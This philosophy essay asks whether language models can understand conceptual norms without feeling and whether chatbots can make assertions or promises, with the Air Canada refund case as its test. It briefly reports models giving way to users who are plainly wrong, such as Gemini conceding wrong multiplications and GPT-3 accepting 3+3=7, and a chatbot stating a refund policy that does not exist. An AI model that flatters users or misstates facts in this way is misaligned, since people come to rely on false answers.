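"The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979). He pointed out that following even a simple story often requires understanding why somebody would be ashamed or proud. He thought only a being who cared about its own life as a whole could understand this.

Haugeland later applied a similar idea to norms, arguing in *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) that people who play chess have to insist on the rules. If a rook moved diagonally and neither player minded, they wouldn't be playing chess, even if every other move was legal. Likewise, a scientist who gets an impossible result has to find the error or give up something she believed. On this view, a machine that produced correct sentences but had no stake in their being correct would not be bound by any norms.

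This is an attractive explanation of why a thermometer makes no commitments. But although Haugeland's word "damn" can suggest a feeling, his argument depends on a refusal to let a mistake stand. He didn't think that other animals were committed to standards in this way, although they feel things. If he is right, feeling isn't enough for commitment, and we would need a separate argument to show that it is necessary. A machine that always rechecked an impossible result, and gave up whatever had led to it, would behave as Haugeland's scientist does. Someone could insist that the machine still didn't care, but they would have to explain what caring would add to its treatment of evidence.

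Companies also make commitments without feeling anything. A shipping firm that signs a contract has to deliver the goods, and if it fails, it loses money and its customers' trust. Haugeland's defenders can reply that a firm consists of people who care about their jobs and serves customers who care about their goods. So the example shows that something can be bound by a commitment without feeling anything itself, but not that there could be norms in a world where nobody cared about anything. A single machine among people might likewise be bound by its commitments without feeling anything.

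Other philosophers emphasise the body. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that understanding everyday life depends on practical skills that nobody could write down as rules. Joseph Rouse, in *Articulating the World* (2015), treats language as part of the environment that human beings have built and adapted to, so that conceptual understanding is one way an organism lives in its surroundings. Okrent's view that animals have goals because they have to keep themselves alive fits well with this, and would distinguish animals from computers, which don't starve if they get something wrong.

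Brandom can accept much of this as an account of how concept use arises. He thinks people learn to talk because creatures with human bodies and habits respond to a certain kind of training. But children also learn to count on their fingers, even though counting doesn't require them. Rouse would say the comparison is misleading, because concepts still depend on what people are trying to do with them. That seems right about concepts such as "chair" or "medicine". It seems much less plausible for "prime number", and even for "chair" it shows only that a speaker has to know what people want chairs for, not that she has to want to sit down herself.

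These arguments suggest that human concepts could hardly have developed without sentience, which is a good reason to be careful when generalising from human speakers to machines. However, none of them rules out sapience without sentience.

### Whom people could wrong

The question has moral consequences because philosophers disagree about what gives something moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake how others treat it. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer ground moral status in the capacity to suffer or enjoy things, which is "sentience" in the narrower sense that Birch (2024) also uses in *The Edge of Sentience*. On Bentham and Singer's view, a newborn baby has moral status even if she has no concepts. A machine that could argue about ethics but felt nothing would have none, so nobody could wrong it by switching it off.

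Chalmers challenges this view in *Reality+* (2022). He imagines "Vulcans", loosely based on the characters in *Star Trek*, who see, think and make plans but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one merely for convenience. Most people would probably agree, which suggests that suffering and enjoyment aren't all that matters. However, the Vulcans are conscious, so the example doesn't support the idea that a machine with no awareness would have moral status, and Chalmers doesn't believe it would.

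Kant grounds moral status in rational agency. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that rational beings are ends in themselves and that beings without reason are mere things. On this view, a machine would have moral status if it could set its own ends and act on principles it accepted, whether or not it felt anything. Sapience alone might not be enough, since a machine could reason very well for other people's purposes without having any of its own.

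Babies are a well-known problem for this view because they aren't rational agents yet. Some Kantians answer that a baby will become one, but a crown prince doesn't have a king's powers just because he will inherit them. Boyle's idea that a baby is an immature animal of a rational kind is a better answer, though it requires an explanation of why belonging to a kind should matter so much. Korsgaard avoids the problem in *Fellow Creatures* by arguing that people have duties to other animals because things can be good or bad for them, and the same is true of babies.

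A third view appeals to desires. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that one important account explains harm in terms of whether someone's desires are satisfied, though they add that consciousness may also be necessary. This account depends heavily on what a desire is. Brandom explains wanting to stay dry as endorsing a pattern of reasoning that ends in opening an umbrella. A machine could perhaps endorse such a pattern without feeling anything, and thwarting its desire to stay dry might then harm it. But a hungry baby wants milk without endorsing any pattern of reasoning.

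Anyone who wants to include the baby therefore needs a simpler notion of desire, such as the goal-directed behaviour that Brandom allows animals. But a chess program also pursues a goal, and hardly anyone thinks that beating it harms it. Requiring consciousness as well would exclude the chess program but not the baby. It would also exclude the unfeeling machine, however well it could explain what it wanted and why.

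## Whether language models grasp conceptual norms

Language models can explain in good prose what they have done and why, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. If sapience doesn't require feeling, they are the obvious candidates for sapience without feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have concepts, and much of the disagreement is about what training could have given the models.

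Developers begin with a neural network, which contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it an enormous amount of text, split into words and fragments of words called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For instance, "red" becomes more likely after "the coat is scarlet, so it is", and "green" becomes less likely. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore show people several answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the weights to favour the kind of answer people prefer. More recently they have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model produces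 many attempts at each problem, and the program adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct answers.

### The charge of regularism

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" concludes that models trained in these ways don't understand anything. Mirco Sambrotta defends and extends its argument in his *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

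1. To understand a sentence is to grasp the norms for inferring with it, which settle what follows from it and what it rules out.
2. Grasping a norm means responding to it as a norm. Behaviour that merely fits a pattern, however closely, isn't enough.
3. Training gives a language model only statistical patterns, namely which tokens tend to occur with which.
4. So a language model's output fits the patterns of good inference, but the model doesn't follow the norms. It only simulates understanding.

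The first premise is a version of the norm claim, and the second is Brandom's objection to regularism. Sambrotta also argues that language models have mastered norms about which words follow which, rather than conceptual norms, so a better model of the same sort would only be a better simulation. He therefore denies that models are like small children who have grasped some conceptual norms and will pick up the rest.

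Critics often compare language models with parrots, a comparison that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made famous in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots". But Brandom's parrot says "red" when it sees something red and infers nothing. A model trained only on text does nearly the reverse. It has never responded to anything red, but it will continue "it's scarlet" with "it's red" and treat "it's green" as a contradiction. Pete Wolfendale, a philosopher who calls himself a card-carrying inferentialist, says in Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations* that a blind biologist can do without recognising tigers by sight, but not without knowing that tigers are animals. If he is right, text-only models have the more important of the two abilities, provided they really are inferring.

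The second premise is plausible, but it allows that something whose behaviour fits a pattern could also be following a norm. People who follow rules behave in regular ways too. The argument therefore depends on the word "only" in the third premise.

### Lists and methods

Developers train language models to predict the next token, but this doesn't determine how a network does it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a simple case in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network on 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. At first the network got only those sums right, as if it had memorised them. After much more training it got the others right too. The researchers examined its weights and found that it was treating numbers as angles and adding them by combining rotations.

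A network can learn from examples either a list of answers to sums or a method of working them out using rotations. Both are statistical patterns, so knowing that training instils such patterns doesn't tell us which one a model has learned. Even if it has learned the method, that doesn't establish a norm. Kripke's sceptic could ask why the network ought to add rather than do whatever it would do if some of its weights were faulty, and we couldn't answer him by examining the weights, though he would raise the same problem about a person.

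### Correction by people and by programs

Sambrotta thinks children, unlike models, learn language from people who treat what the children say as right or wrong and hold them responsible for it. He acknowledges that people also give models feedback, but argues that this only adjusts statistics. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, see this feedback as a form of the sanctions that Brandom's account starts from.

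The details of the feedback matter here. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would. Suppose that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b*. The reward model's error on this pair is

error = −ln σ(score of *a* − score of *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If the reward model scores *a* at 3 and *b* at 1, it in effect predicts with probability σ(2), or about 0.88, that people will prefer *a*, and its error is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.12 and the error rises to 2.13. Training reduces these errors. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from how it wrote before.

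The reward model learns which answer people preferred, but not why. A person who rejects an answer because it is false provides the same information as one who rejects it because it is rude. If people regularly prefer confident falsehoods to hesitant truths, the language model trained on their preferences will produce confident falsehoods. This feedback fits many rules, as do the beatings outside the hut.

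When a model is trained on checked answers, its probabilities come to depend on what turned out to be correct as well as on what people tend to write. A program that checks sums will reject "68 + 57 = 115" even if that is the most common continuation in the training text and most people find it convincing. So Sambrotta is wrong to say that models learn at most which words typically follow others. This training can also change what a model does before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers and a prescribed layout, and that the model increasingly went back over its earlier steps before answering.

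It is less clear whether this is correction in the sense Brandom needs. The program usually checks only the answer, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward. Recalibrating a thermostat also corrects it, but doesn't make it answerable to reasons.

Sellars used the term "pattern-governed behaviour" for something between following a rule and merely conforming to one. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), he distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be, such as the rule that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can't obey that rule, but a clockmaker can, by building the clock so that it strikes on time. Similarly, parents see to it that a child says "red" when she sees red things, long before she has any idea of a rule. Her speech fits the pattern because her parents are following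 a rule.

The description suits trained models quite well. A model gets sums right because its developers wanted them right and set up a program to correct it until they were. That is more than accidental conformity, but it doesn't yet distinguish the model from the clock. For Sellars, the child differs from the clock because she grows up to be one of the people who criticise and train others. Unlike clocks, models already do a little of this. Arai and Tsugawa mention that developers sometimes use one model's judgments, instead of people's, to train another. They go too far when they call this a discursive space with no humans in it, since people choose the judging model and tell it what to look for.

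Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, sets two conditions for holding a machine responsible. It must be able to learn from its mistakes, and people must be able to reward and punish it. Models meet the first condition, at least while developers are training them. Sambrotta argues that they fail the second because a machine that can't suffer or enjoy anything can't appreciate a punishment or a reward. But a shipping firm can't suffer either, and its customers still hold it responsible.

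### Whether the argument excludes people too

A neuroscientist who examined Ann's brain while she talked about the coat would find cells that respond more or less readily because of what has happened to them before, but no norms. If consisting of dispositions prevented something from following a norm, people couldn't follow one either.

Sambrotta has an answer to this in the remark of Wittgenstein's that gave his 2023 paper its title: if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. On this view, whether someone is following a rule doesn't depend on what goes on inside her, so it doesn't matter that the neuroscientist finds only dispositions. But the same answer undermines his argument about models. If nothing inside Ann could show that she is following a norm, then finding only statistics inside a model can't show that it isn't. The third premise would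 need to be about how people treat models and what part models play in the practice of giving reasons.

Arai and Tsugawa use a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to suggest that a practice consists of norms when its members describe it and of dispositions when outsiders do. A visitor could predict that drivers will stop at red lights without thinking that they ought to, while the drivers think they owe it to one another to stop. Both descriptions can be correct, which explains how Ann can be a physical system and also follow rules. But this doesn't tell us what counts as a member of a practice, such as why drivers hold one another, but not the traffic lights, to rules.

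Another possible answer is that people, unlike models, have the right history, since others have treated them as answerable from infancy. This difference is real, but followers of Brandom can't easily rely on it, because he requires only that speakers keep score in the right way, however they came to do so. Marchettoni applies the same idea to neural networks, arguing that the networks' extreme complexity doesn't prevent systems built on them from being rational agents.

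*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the paper, models generate candidate moves in the game, people decide what standing the moves have, and the models don't keep score. People do have the last word at present, but a pupil can keep track of what she is committed to even though her teacher has the last word about her sums. One can test whether a model can keep track of commitments.

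### How well inferentialism fits

Arai and Tsugawa mostly discuss a different question: which theory of meaning best describes what models do. Programmers wrote the rules of logic into older artificial intelligence systems, but a language model has no such rules. It learns to infer "it's a fruit" from "it's an apple" from the way people write, without first learning that all apples are fruit and then applying a rule. This resembles material inference, which Brandom thinks comes before logic.

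Fodor and Lepore objected that inferentialists can't separate "all bachelors are unmarried", which seems true because of what the words mean, from "brown cows are dangerous", which could only be true because of what cows are like. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a language model learns both sentences in the same way, with nothing to mark which kind each one is. This shows that something can produce fluent language without drawing the distinction, but the distinction could still be real.

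They also look at pronouns. Given the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", an older model called BERT links "it" strongly with "that" and "pig". This fits Brandom's idea that a word can get its subject matter from an earlier word rather than directly from an object. They admit that other parts of his theory fit less well, because models work with continuous quantities and his theory uses separate propositions. They leave open whether models are sapient.

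Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth is harder to accept. They propose that what is true for a model depends on a consensus it reaches with people through feedback. They point out that if someone replaced "apples are red" with "apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would adopt the change. On a consensus theory, if the people giving feedback accepted it too, nobody would be mistaken. But a whole town can be wrong about a forged banknote, and a theory that replaces correctness with agreement is a kind of regularism about communities. So they make a good case that models handle sentences much as inferentialists say speakers do, but not that models are bound by norms.

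### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach an even more negative conclusion than Sambrotta. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that models don't have such intentions.

To defend the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what she meant by "bat", even though her listeners had every reason to interpret her differently. They argue that the point also applies to unambiguous words, because any series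 of sounds could belong to many possible languages. For Sita to have had the intention, it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to say "bat", even if she didn't form the intention consciously.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a model plays this role. The letters "b", "a", "t" enter the network as the same code whether the text is about animals or cricket. And if English speakers had written the same sentences but meant very different things by them, training would have produced the same model. Readers who find meaning in its output are supplying it themselves, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning".

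The point about the code is true only where text enters the network. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, current models change the representation of a word to suit the words around it. The state associated with "bat" therefore differs between an answer about flying mammals, where it leads the model to mention wings, and a conversation about cricket, where it leads the model to mention willow. If an intention can be as simple as a concept that leads someone to produce a word, these states look rather like two different intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the states are connected only with other words, not with bats.

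The possibility that speakers might have meant something else doesn't settle the matter either. Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Someone there might be internally the same as an English speaker, in every way that matters, but mean something different by "water". Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept views of this kind, so they should accept that a model's words could mean one thing even though an identical model trained in a different community would have meant another.

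### Borrowed meaning

Models get their words from people, so perhaps they get the connection with bats from people too. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) discuss a case like this one. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him.

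Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that someone who borrows a name from other speakers must intend to use it as they do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark hasn't borrowed it. But in this case a new intention breaks the link with the emperor, and it doesn't follow that keeping the link also requires an intention.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives an example in which nobody has the relevant person in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel". The name refers to one of them because of the general intentions of the programmers and the bank's employees. This seems right, but the bank has a record that connects the message with one customer, and a language model often has no such record.

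Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects the demand that models first connect their symbols with things. He traces this demand to the theory that thinking is computation over inner symbols, and argues that it applies to natural language only if we accept questionable theories of meaning. Bartmann and Heinrichs hold that models' outputs get their meaning from human practice. If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong about the outputs, but models may still understand nothing, just as a phrasebook contains meaningful sentences without understanding them.

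Wolfendale thinks models are more involved than that. *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, a summary of one of his posts, reports that he compares their output to rumours. Perhaps nobody in particular intended a rumour, but people can interpret it, question it and trace its source. He also points out that most of us talk about black holes without having observed one, because we rely on experts. He agrees with the critics that current models lack beliefs, intentions and a stable view of the world. He thinks they differ from us because others can ask us for our reasons and reshape our views.

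Comparing language models to rumours explains how words can have content without a single author. But it underrates models in one respect, because models, unlike rumours, can answer questions. Wolfendale is still right that a creature or system can take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons to a limited degree. Beisecker's hooting animals could be wrong about berries before they could reason about them. A model might be at an unusual stage of its own, where it can make many inferences but has very little responsibility for what it says.

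### Full and modest attribution

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They then assume that whoever answers a question understands it, that whoever understands and answers it knows something, and that whoever knows something has beliefs. They criticise opponents who say that a model is "just" a device for predicting tokens, because describing how something works doesn't show what it can't do. When critics point to models' mistakes, Cappelen and Dever reply that people make similar ones.

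This last reply is fair, since a person who reasons badly is still reasoning. The argument's weakness is its starting observation that ChatGPT answers questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that answering requires belief and conclude that, because ChatGPT has no beliefs, it doesn't literally answer anything. Cappelen and Dever would say that the observation is more certain than any theory of belief. People often reason this way about one another, but they also say that a satnav "thinks" they are on the motorway, and few mean it literally.

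Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street are more cautious in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They consider two ways of explaining away a model's apparent mind: showing that its abilities fail in unfamiliar cases, and giving a different account of what causes its behaviour. They argue that neither rules out every mental state. They think our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models gives us some reason to think models have them, as long as we understand those states in an undemanding sense. They advise much more caution about consciousness.

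This is a reasonable view of belief, but it isn't an answer to Sambrotta, because his notion of understanding is demanding. If a belief is a state that helps to explain behaviour in certain ways, a model or a dog can have beliefs without being responsible for any of them.

### Which claims the positions rely on

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about what models can do to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. In the dispute over whether models grasp conceptual norms, many of those disagreements are about the norm claim and the practice claim.

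| Position | Claims it relies on | Conclusion about current models |
|---|---|---|
| *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* | Norm claim and practice claim | They simulate understanding |
| Sambrotta in 2023 | The same, and that punishing something requires that it can suffer | They are not yet responsible, so not yet language users |
| *Asymmetric Communication* | Norm claim and practice claim | They supply moves for people to assess |
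| Marchettoni | Norm claim and practice claim | They qualify if they can play the game |
| Arai and Tsugawa | Norm claim and practice claim, with feedback as part of the practice | Inferentialism describes them well; their sapience is an open question |
| Wolfendale | Norm claim and practice claim, with room for partial participation | They are in the game without strictly playing it |
| Bartmann and Heinrichs | Only that human practice gives words their meaning | They borrow meaning |
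| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None; meaning depends on intentions | Their outputs are meaningless |
| Cappelen and Dever | None; mental abilities come together | They understand, believe and intend |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | None; belief can be undemanding | They may have beliefs and desires |

The first six positions rely on the same two claims but reach very different conclusions because they differ on what it takes to be a participant. Someone could therefore accept everything Brandom says about concepts and still not know whether a language model has any.

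None of the ten uses the reasons claim to decide whether models have concepts, but that claim affects what follows if they don't. Suppose a model is asked to book a flight and chooses the earlier of two because it is cheaper. If the model has no concepts and the reasons claim is true, the price wasn't its reason. If the reasons claim is false, the price may still have been its reason, even if the model has no concepts. To decide whether it was, Glock might ask whether the model acted flexibly in light of the price, while Okrent would ask whether it has any goals of its own.

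## Whether an artificial system can be held to what it says

A court interpreter who translates a witness's alibi can follow every inference in it. She knows, for example, that if he was in Leeds at noon he wasn't in London. But if the alibi is false, only the witness has lied. Someone can therefore understand a claim, and even utter it, without being answerable for its truth. A language model might likewise keep perfect track of what follows from what and still have no commitments of its own.

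Answerability doesn't always require understanding. A tourist who signs a car-hire contract in a language she can't read still has to pay if she scratches the door.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a useful test case. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline gave no such refunds after travel, according to another page of its website, and it refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot may have been a simpler program than a language model, but a language model could easily have made the same mistake.

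Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, and a German court has since rejected a similar defence. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reports that a clinic's chatbot called the clinic's two directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, in a judgment not yet final in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. English claimants also have to look for a company to sue. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) notes that AI systems are not legal persons.

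These decisions settle who has to pay, not who spoke. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay even though the dog did the biting. The Canadian tribunal found only that the airline had carelessly given false information. The philosophical question is sharper if we suppose that the chatbot had said, "I promise that you'll get a refund."

### Five accounts of the promise

On the proxy account, the airline made the promise and the chatbot only delivered it. Philip Nickel (2013) calls it absurd to hold a computer to a promise, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) treat a program's speech as speech on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Here the engineers seem the wrong people to hold to the promise, since they may work for a supplier the passenger has never heard of, but the airline is a plausible choice. Nobody at the airline decided to offer this refund, but the same is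 true when a new clerk misreads the policy, and by putting her at the desk the airline gives passengers reason to take her word as its own. However, the clerk has also spoken for herself, and a passenger can ask her why she said it. On the proxy account, nobody is in her position when a chatbot makes the mistake.

Mallory (2023) thinks that people who talk to chatbots are taking part in make-believe, so a chatbot promises a refund only within the fiction. People can still learn from chatbots, much as they learn from measuring devices and scientific models. On this view, a passenger who relies on a wrong answer is like a driver whose fuel gauge has stuck. He can complain to the manufacturer about the false reading, but he can't accuse the gauge of breaking a promise. This fits the tribunal's finding about false information, but it describes the passenger less well, since someone booking a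 flight to a funeral doesn't seem to be pretending anything. Mallory could reply that people often play along without noticing, as they do when they plead with a car that won't start. But the airline invited passengers to rely on the chatbot's answers, and it would be odd to invite that if the answers were part of a fiction.

Williams and Bayne (2024) find the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it equally hard to dismiss. In *Chatting with Bots*, they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, modelled on how children learn to assert things. If a three-year-old promises a visitor that Daddy will make pancakes, her statement can be false and her father may correct her, but the visitor has no right to pancakes. Likewise, on this view, if a chatbot tells a passenger she will get a refund, she has some reason to expect one but no claim against the chatbot. The comparison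 is helpful, but adults take a child's half-promises seriously partly because doing so teaches her to make real ones, whereas complaining to a chatbot usually teaches it nothing because its weights don't change.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. In their view, a model trained only to continue text fails the first condition. A model that developers have trained further to be correct may meet that condition but still fails the second. Their reason, which Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is that a chatbot has no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for it, even if users mark it down for a false answer and developers pass this on to it. On this account, a chatbot that tells a user a refund is available has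 neither asserted this nor promised a refund.

It isn't clear that sanctions have to be bad for the speaker. A dying man with no family may no longer care what anyone thinks of him and have nothing left to lose, but he can still lie to his nurse. Butlin and Viebahn could say that he belongs to a practice in which sanctions normally matter, but then a chatbot might belong to it too.

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, holds that a speaker must care how others assess her contributions and must assess theirs. He asked models to multiply two large numbers and then disputed their answers. Google's Gemini always gave way, even when he was clearly wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o offered each time to compute the answer again. He thinks neither behaved like a speaker who cares. That seems right about Gemini, but an accountant who cared about her figures might well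 offer to recalculate them, as GPT-4o did.

Sambrotta, who doubts that machines can yet bear responsibility, regards the chatbot's promise as a degenerate speech act. In an example from J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces its name. He uses the right words, but the act misfires because he has no authority to name the ship. The chatbot's promise might misfire because there is no one to take on the obligation. People readily take it for a promise because the words are right. But if it misfired, the passenger gets no money unless the airline is liable on some other ground.

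These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since someone can hold both that the chatbot's own promise misfired and that the airline made a valid one through it. They differ on whether the chatbot itself did anything that others could hold it to.

### Who would owe the refund

Even if chatbots could make promises, it would be unclear what had made this one. The trained network is a poor candidate, partly because it might also be answering customers of a rival airline. Even for one airline, it may answer thousands of customers at once, with some answers saying that the airline gives refunds after travel and others saying that it doesn't. If each answer committed the network, it would constantly have incompatible commitments, and on Brandom's account it would be entitled to none of them.

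A single conversation is more promising, because the model has access to all its earlier statements and can detect a conflict and retract one of them. However, Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that such a correction may last only as long as the conversation, so the model may repeat the mistake if the user asks the same question in a new one. And when a passenger claims a promised refund after his flight, the conversation in which he got the promise is already over.

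In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, such as a helpful assistant. The airline's assistant keeps its name and manner from one conversation to the next, so the passenger could go back to it. The airline can rewrite the character overnight or have another network play it, but that needn't prevent the character from being held to what it said. A public office also passes from one person to another, and a new mayor has to honour the contracts her predecessor signed. She can do so because the town keeps the contracts and has money of its own. The character would need a record shared by all its conversations and some power to pay, both of which the airline already has.

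A man who borrows money and then loses his memory still owes it, so remembering a commitment isn't necessary for having one. He does need a memory, or somebody's records, to repay the loan and to explain what he did with the money. His creditors know whom to ask because he has the same body. With software, people would first have to decide what counts as the same debtor, so a better memory alone would not be enough to hold a machine to what it says.

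Some assistants now keep information from one conversation to the next. Leighton replies that a system can retrieve its earlier statements without treating them as binding on what it says later. That's true, but the difference should show in behaviour. One could test whether the assistant keeps an old promise that has become inconvenient, or at least withdraws it openly.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would openly retract a claim. In a conversation in November 2025, the model had said that AI companions can give "genuine comfort" and that governments shouldn't ban them. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies showed them making people more withdrawn and worsening their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its claim and weaken its case against a ban, but it never said that the claim was false. He concludes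 that it described a revision without quite making one. The distinction is a good one, but the test is too weak to support his conclusion, because the studies were imaginary and a careful person might also have answered "if the data showed that".

### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs his firm a lot of money. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what it did. If people are responsible only for what they could control or foresee, there is a "responsibility gap". Critics reply that this was just an accident, and that people needn't look for a culprit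 every time something goes wrong.

Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots, because a promise is always owed to someone in particular. He imagines a household assistant, "Alexa 2.0", that takes a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six but comes home to a cold dinner. When the owner complains, the assistant promises to do better. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, since the manual said it would make mistakes while learning. Löhr argues that Amazon therefore owes the owner nothing, and that the assistant seems unable to owe anything. He concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

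Löhr accepts the proxy account for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. The refund is much more like the chocolate case than the oven case, so it doesn't leave the kind of gap he describes. His argument about the oven is also doubtful. A restaurant that employs a trainee waiter has to correct his mistakes, even if it puts up a sign saying he is still learning. Amazon could likewise be responsible for selling an assistant that makes promises it can't reliably keep.

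But a company can accept liability for what its chatbot says more easily than it can explain why the chatbot said it. The airline can withdraw the chatbot's promise, apologise and pay, but it may have no idea why the chatbot made it. A clerk who had made the same promise could have explained that she was looking at last year's policy. If the passenger asks the chatbot for its reason, it will probably give one, but nobody may know whether that reason had anything to do with the promise.

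### Testing for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that testing could show whether a system has commitments of its own. He starts from the idea that someone committed to a norm may often fall short of it, but is ready to accept criticism and try to do better. He wants to detect such commitment without first finding beliefs or intentions inside a machine.

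Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has "meta-reflection" towards that goal. This means that it keeps doing as well as it can when its constraints change, switching methods when it has to. Every system has constraints, such as limits on its memory, time or information, and the best method available to it depends on these as well as on its goal and environment. For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead may use the best possible rule of thumb for that depth. If someone lets it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule when a better one is available, it lacks meta-reflection.

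Commitments of this kind come in different strengths. Let B(*x*) be the set of constraints under which *x* stops doing as well as it could. Then

*x* is more strongly committed than *y* if B(*x*) is a proper subset of B(*y*).

Suppose one vegan would eat meat only if she were starving, while another would do so if he were starving or if refusing would offend his host. The first is more strongly committed. But if a third vegan would eat meat only to avoid giving offence, the definition doesn't rank her against the first, since neither vegan's set of exceptions contains the other's.

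On this account, language models already have some commitments. GPT-3 would often give in to a user who insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to the correct answer. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign of a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning, and so as evidence that training can produce more than a disposition to behave regularly. He also describes image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, draw an elephant, apologise, and draw another. He thinks dogs that resist food on a table despite growing temptation also have weak commitments.

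In the refund case, a tester could give a chatbot the goal of stating the airline's policy correctly, then make this harder by hiding the relevant page among hundreds of others or having a customer insist that a manager had already approved his claim. A chatbot that searched again, or said that it couldn't confirm the refund, would show some commitment to accuracy. If it still made a false promise, Fleig-Goldstein would ask which constraint was to blame. He compares this to a driver missing a speed sign. If another car was overtaking her dangerously, she has an excuse. If she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket, and if she was drunk for the third time, she should lose her licence. People have yet to decide how to sort machines' failures in this way, and some of those failures are very unlike ours. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit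 sign.

Fleig-Goldstein's account is a good way of finding out how far to rely on a system, but it is less convincing as an account of what a promise does. A swindler who promises a refund without intending or trying to pay it still owes it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that somebody who is beyond reform counts as incompetent rather than blameworthy, though society may still lock him up. That person's victims could reasonably disagree. Fleig-Goldstein also says that a toaster that fetched or ordered bread whenever it ran out would be committed to making toast, and that a stream finding its way round obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. He adds that weak commitments don't make anything a responsible agent, but strengthening the stream's tendency to flow downhill wouldn't give it an obligation to anyone.

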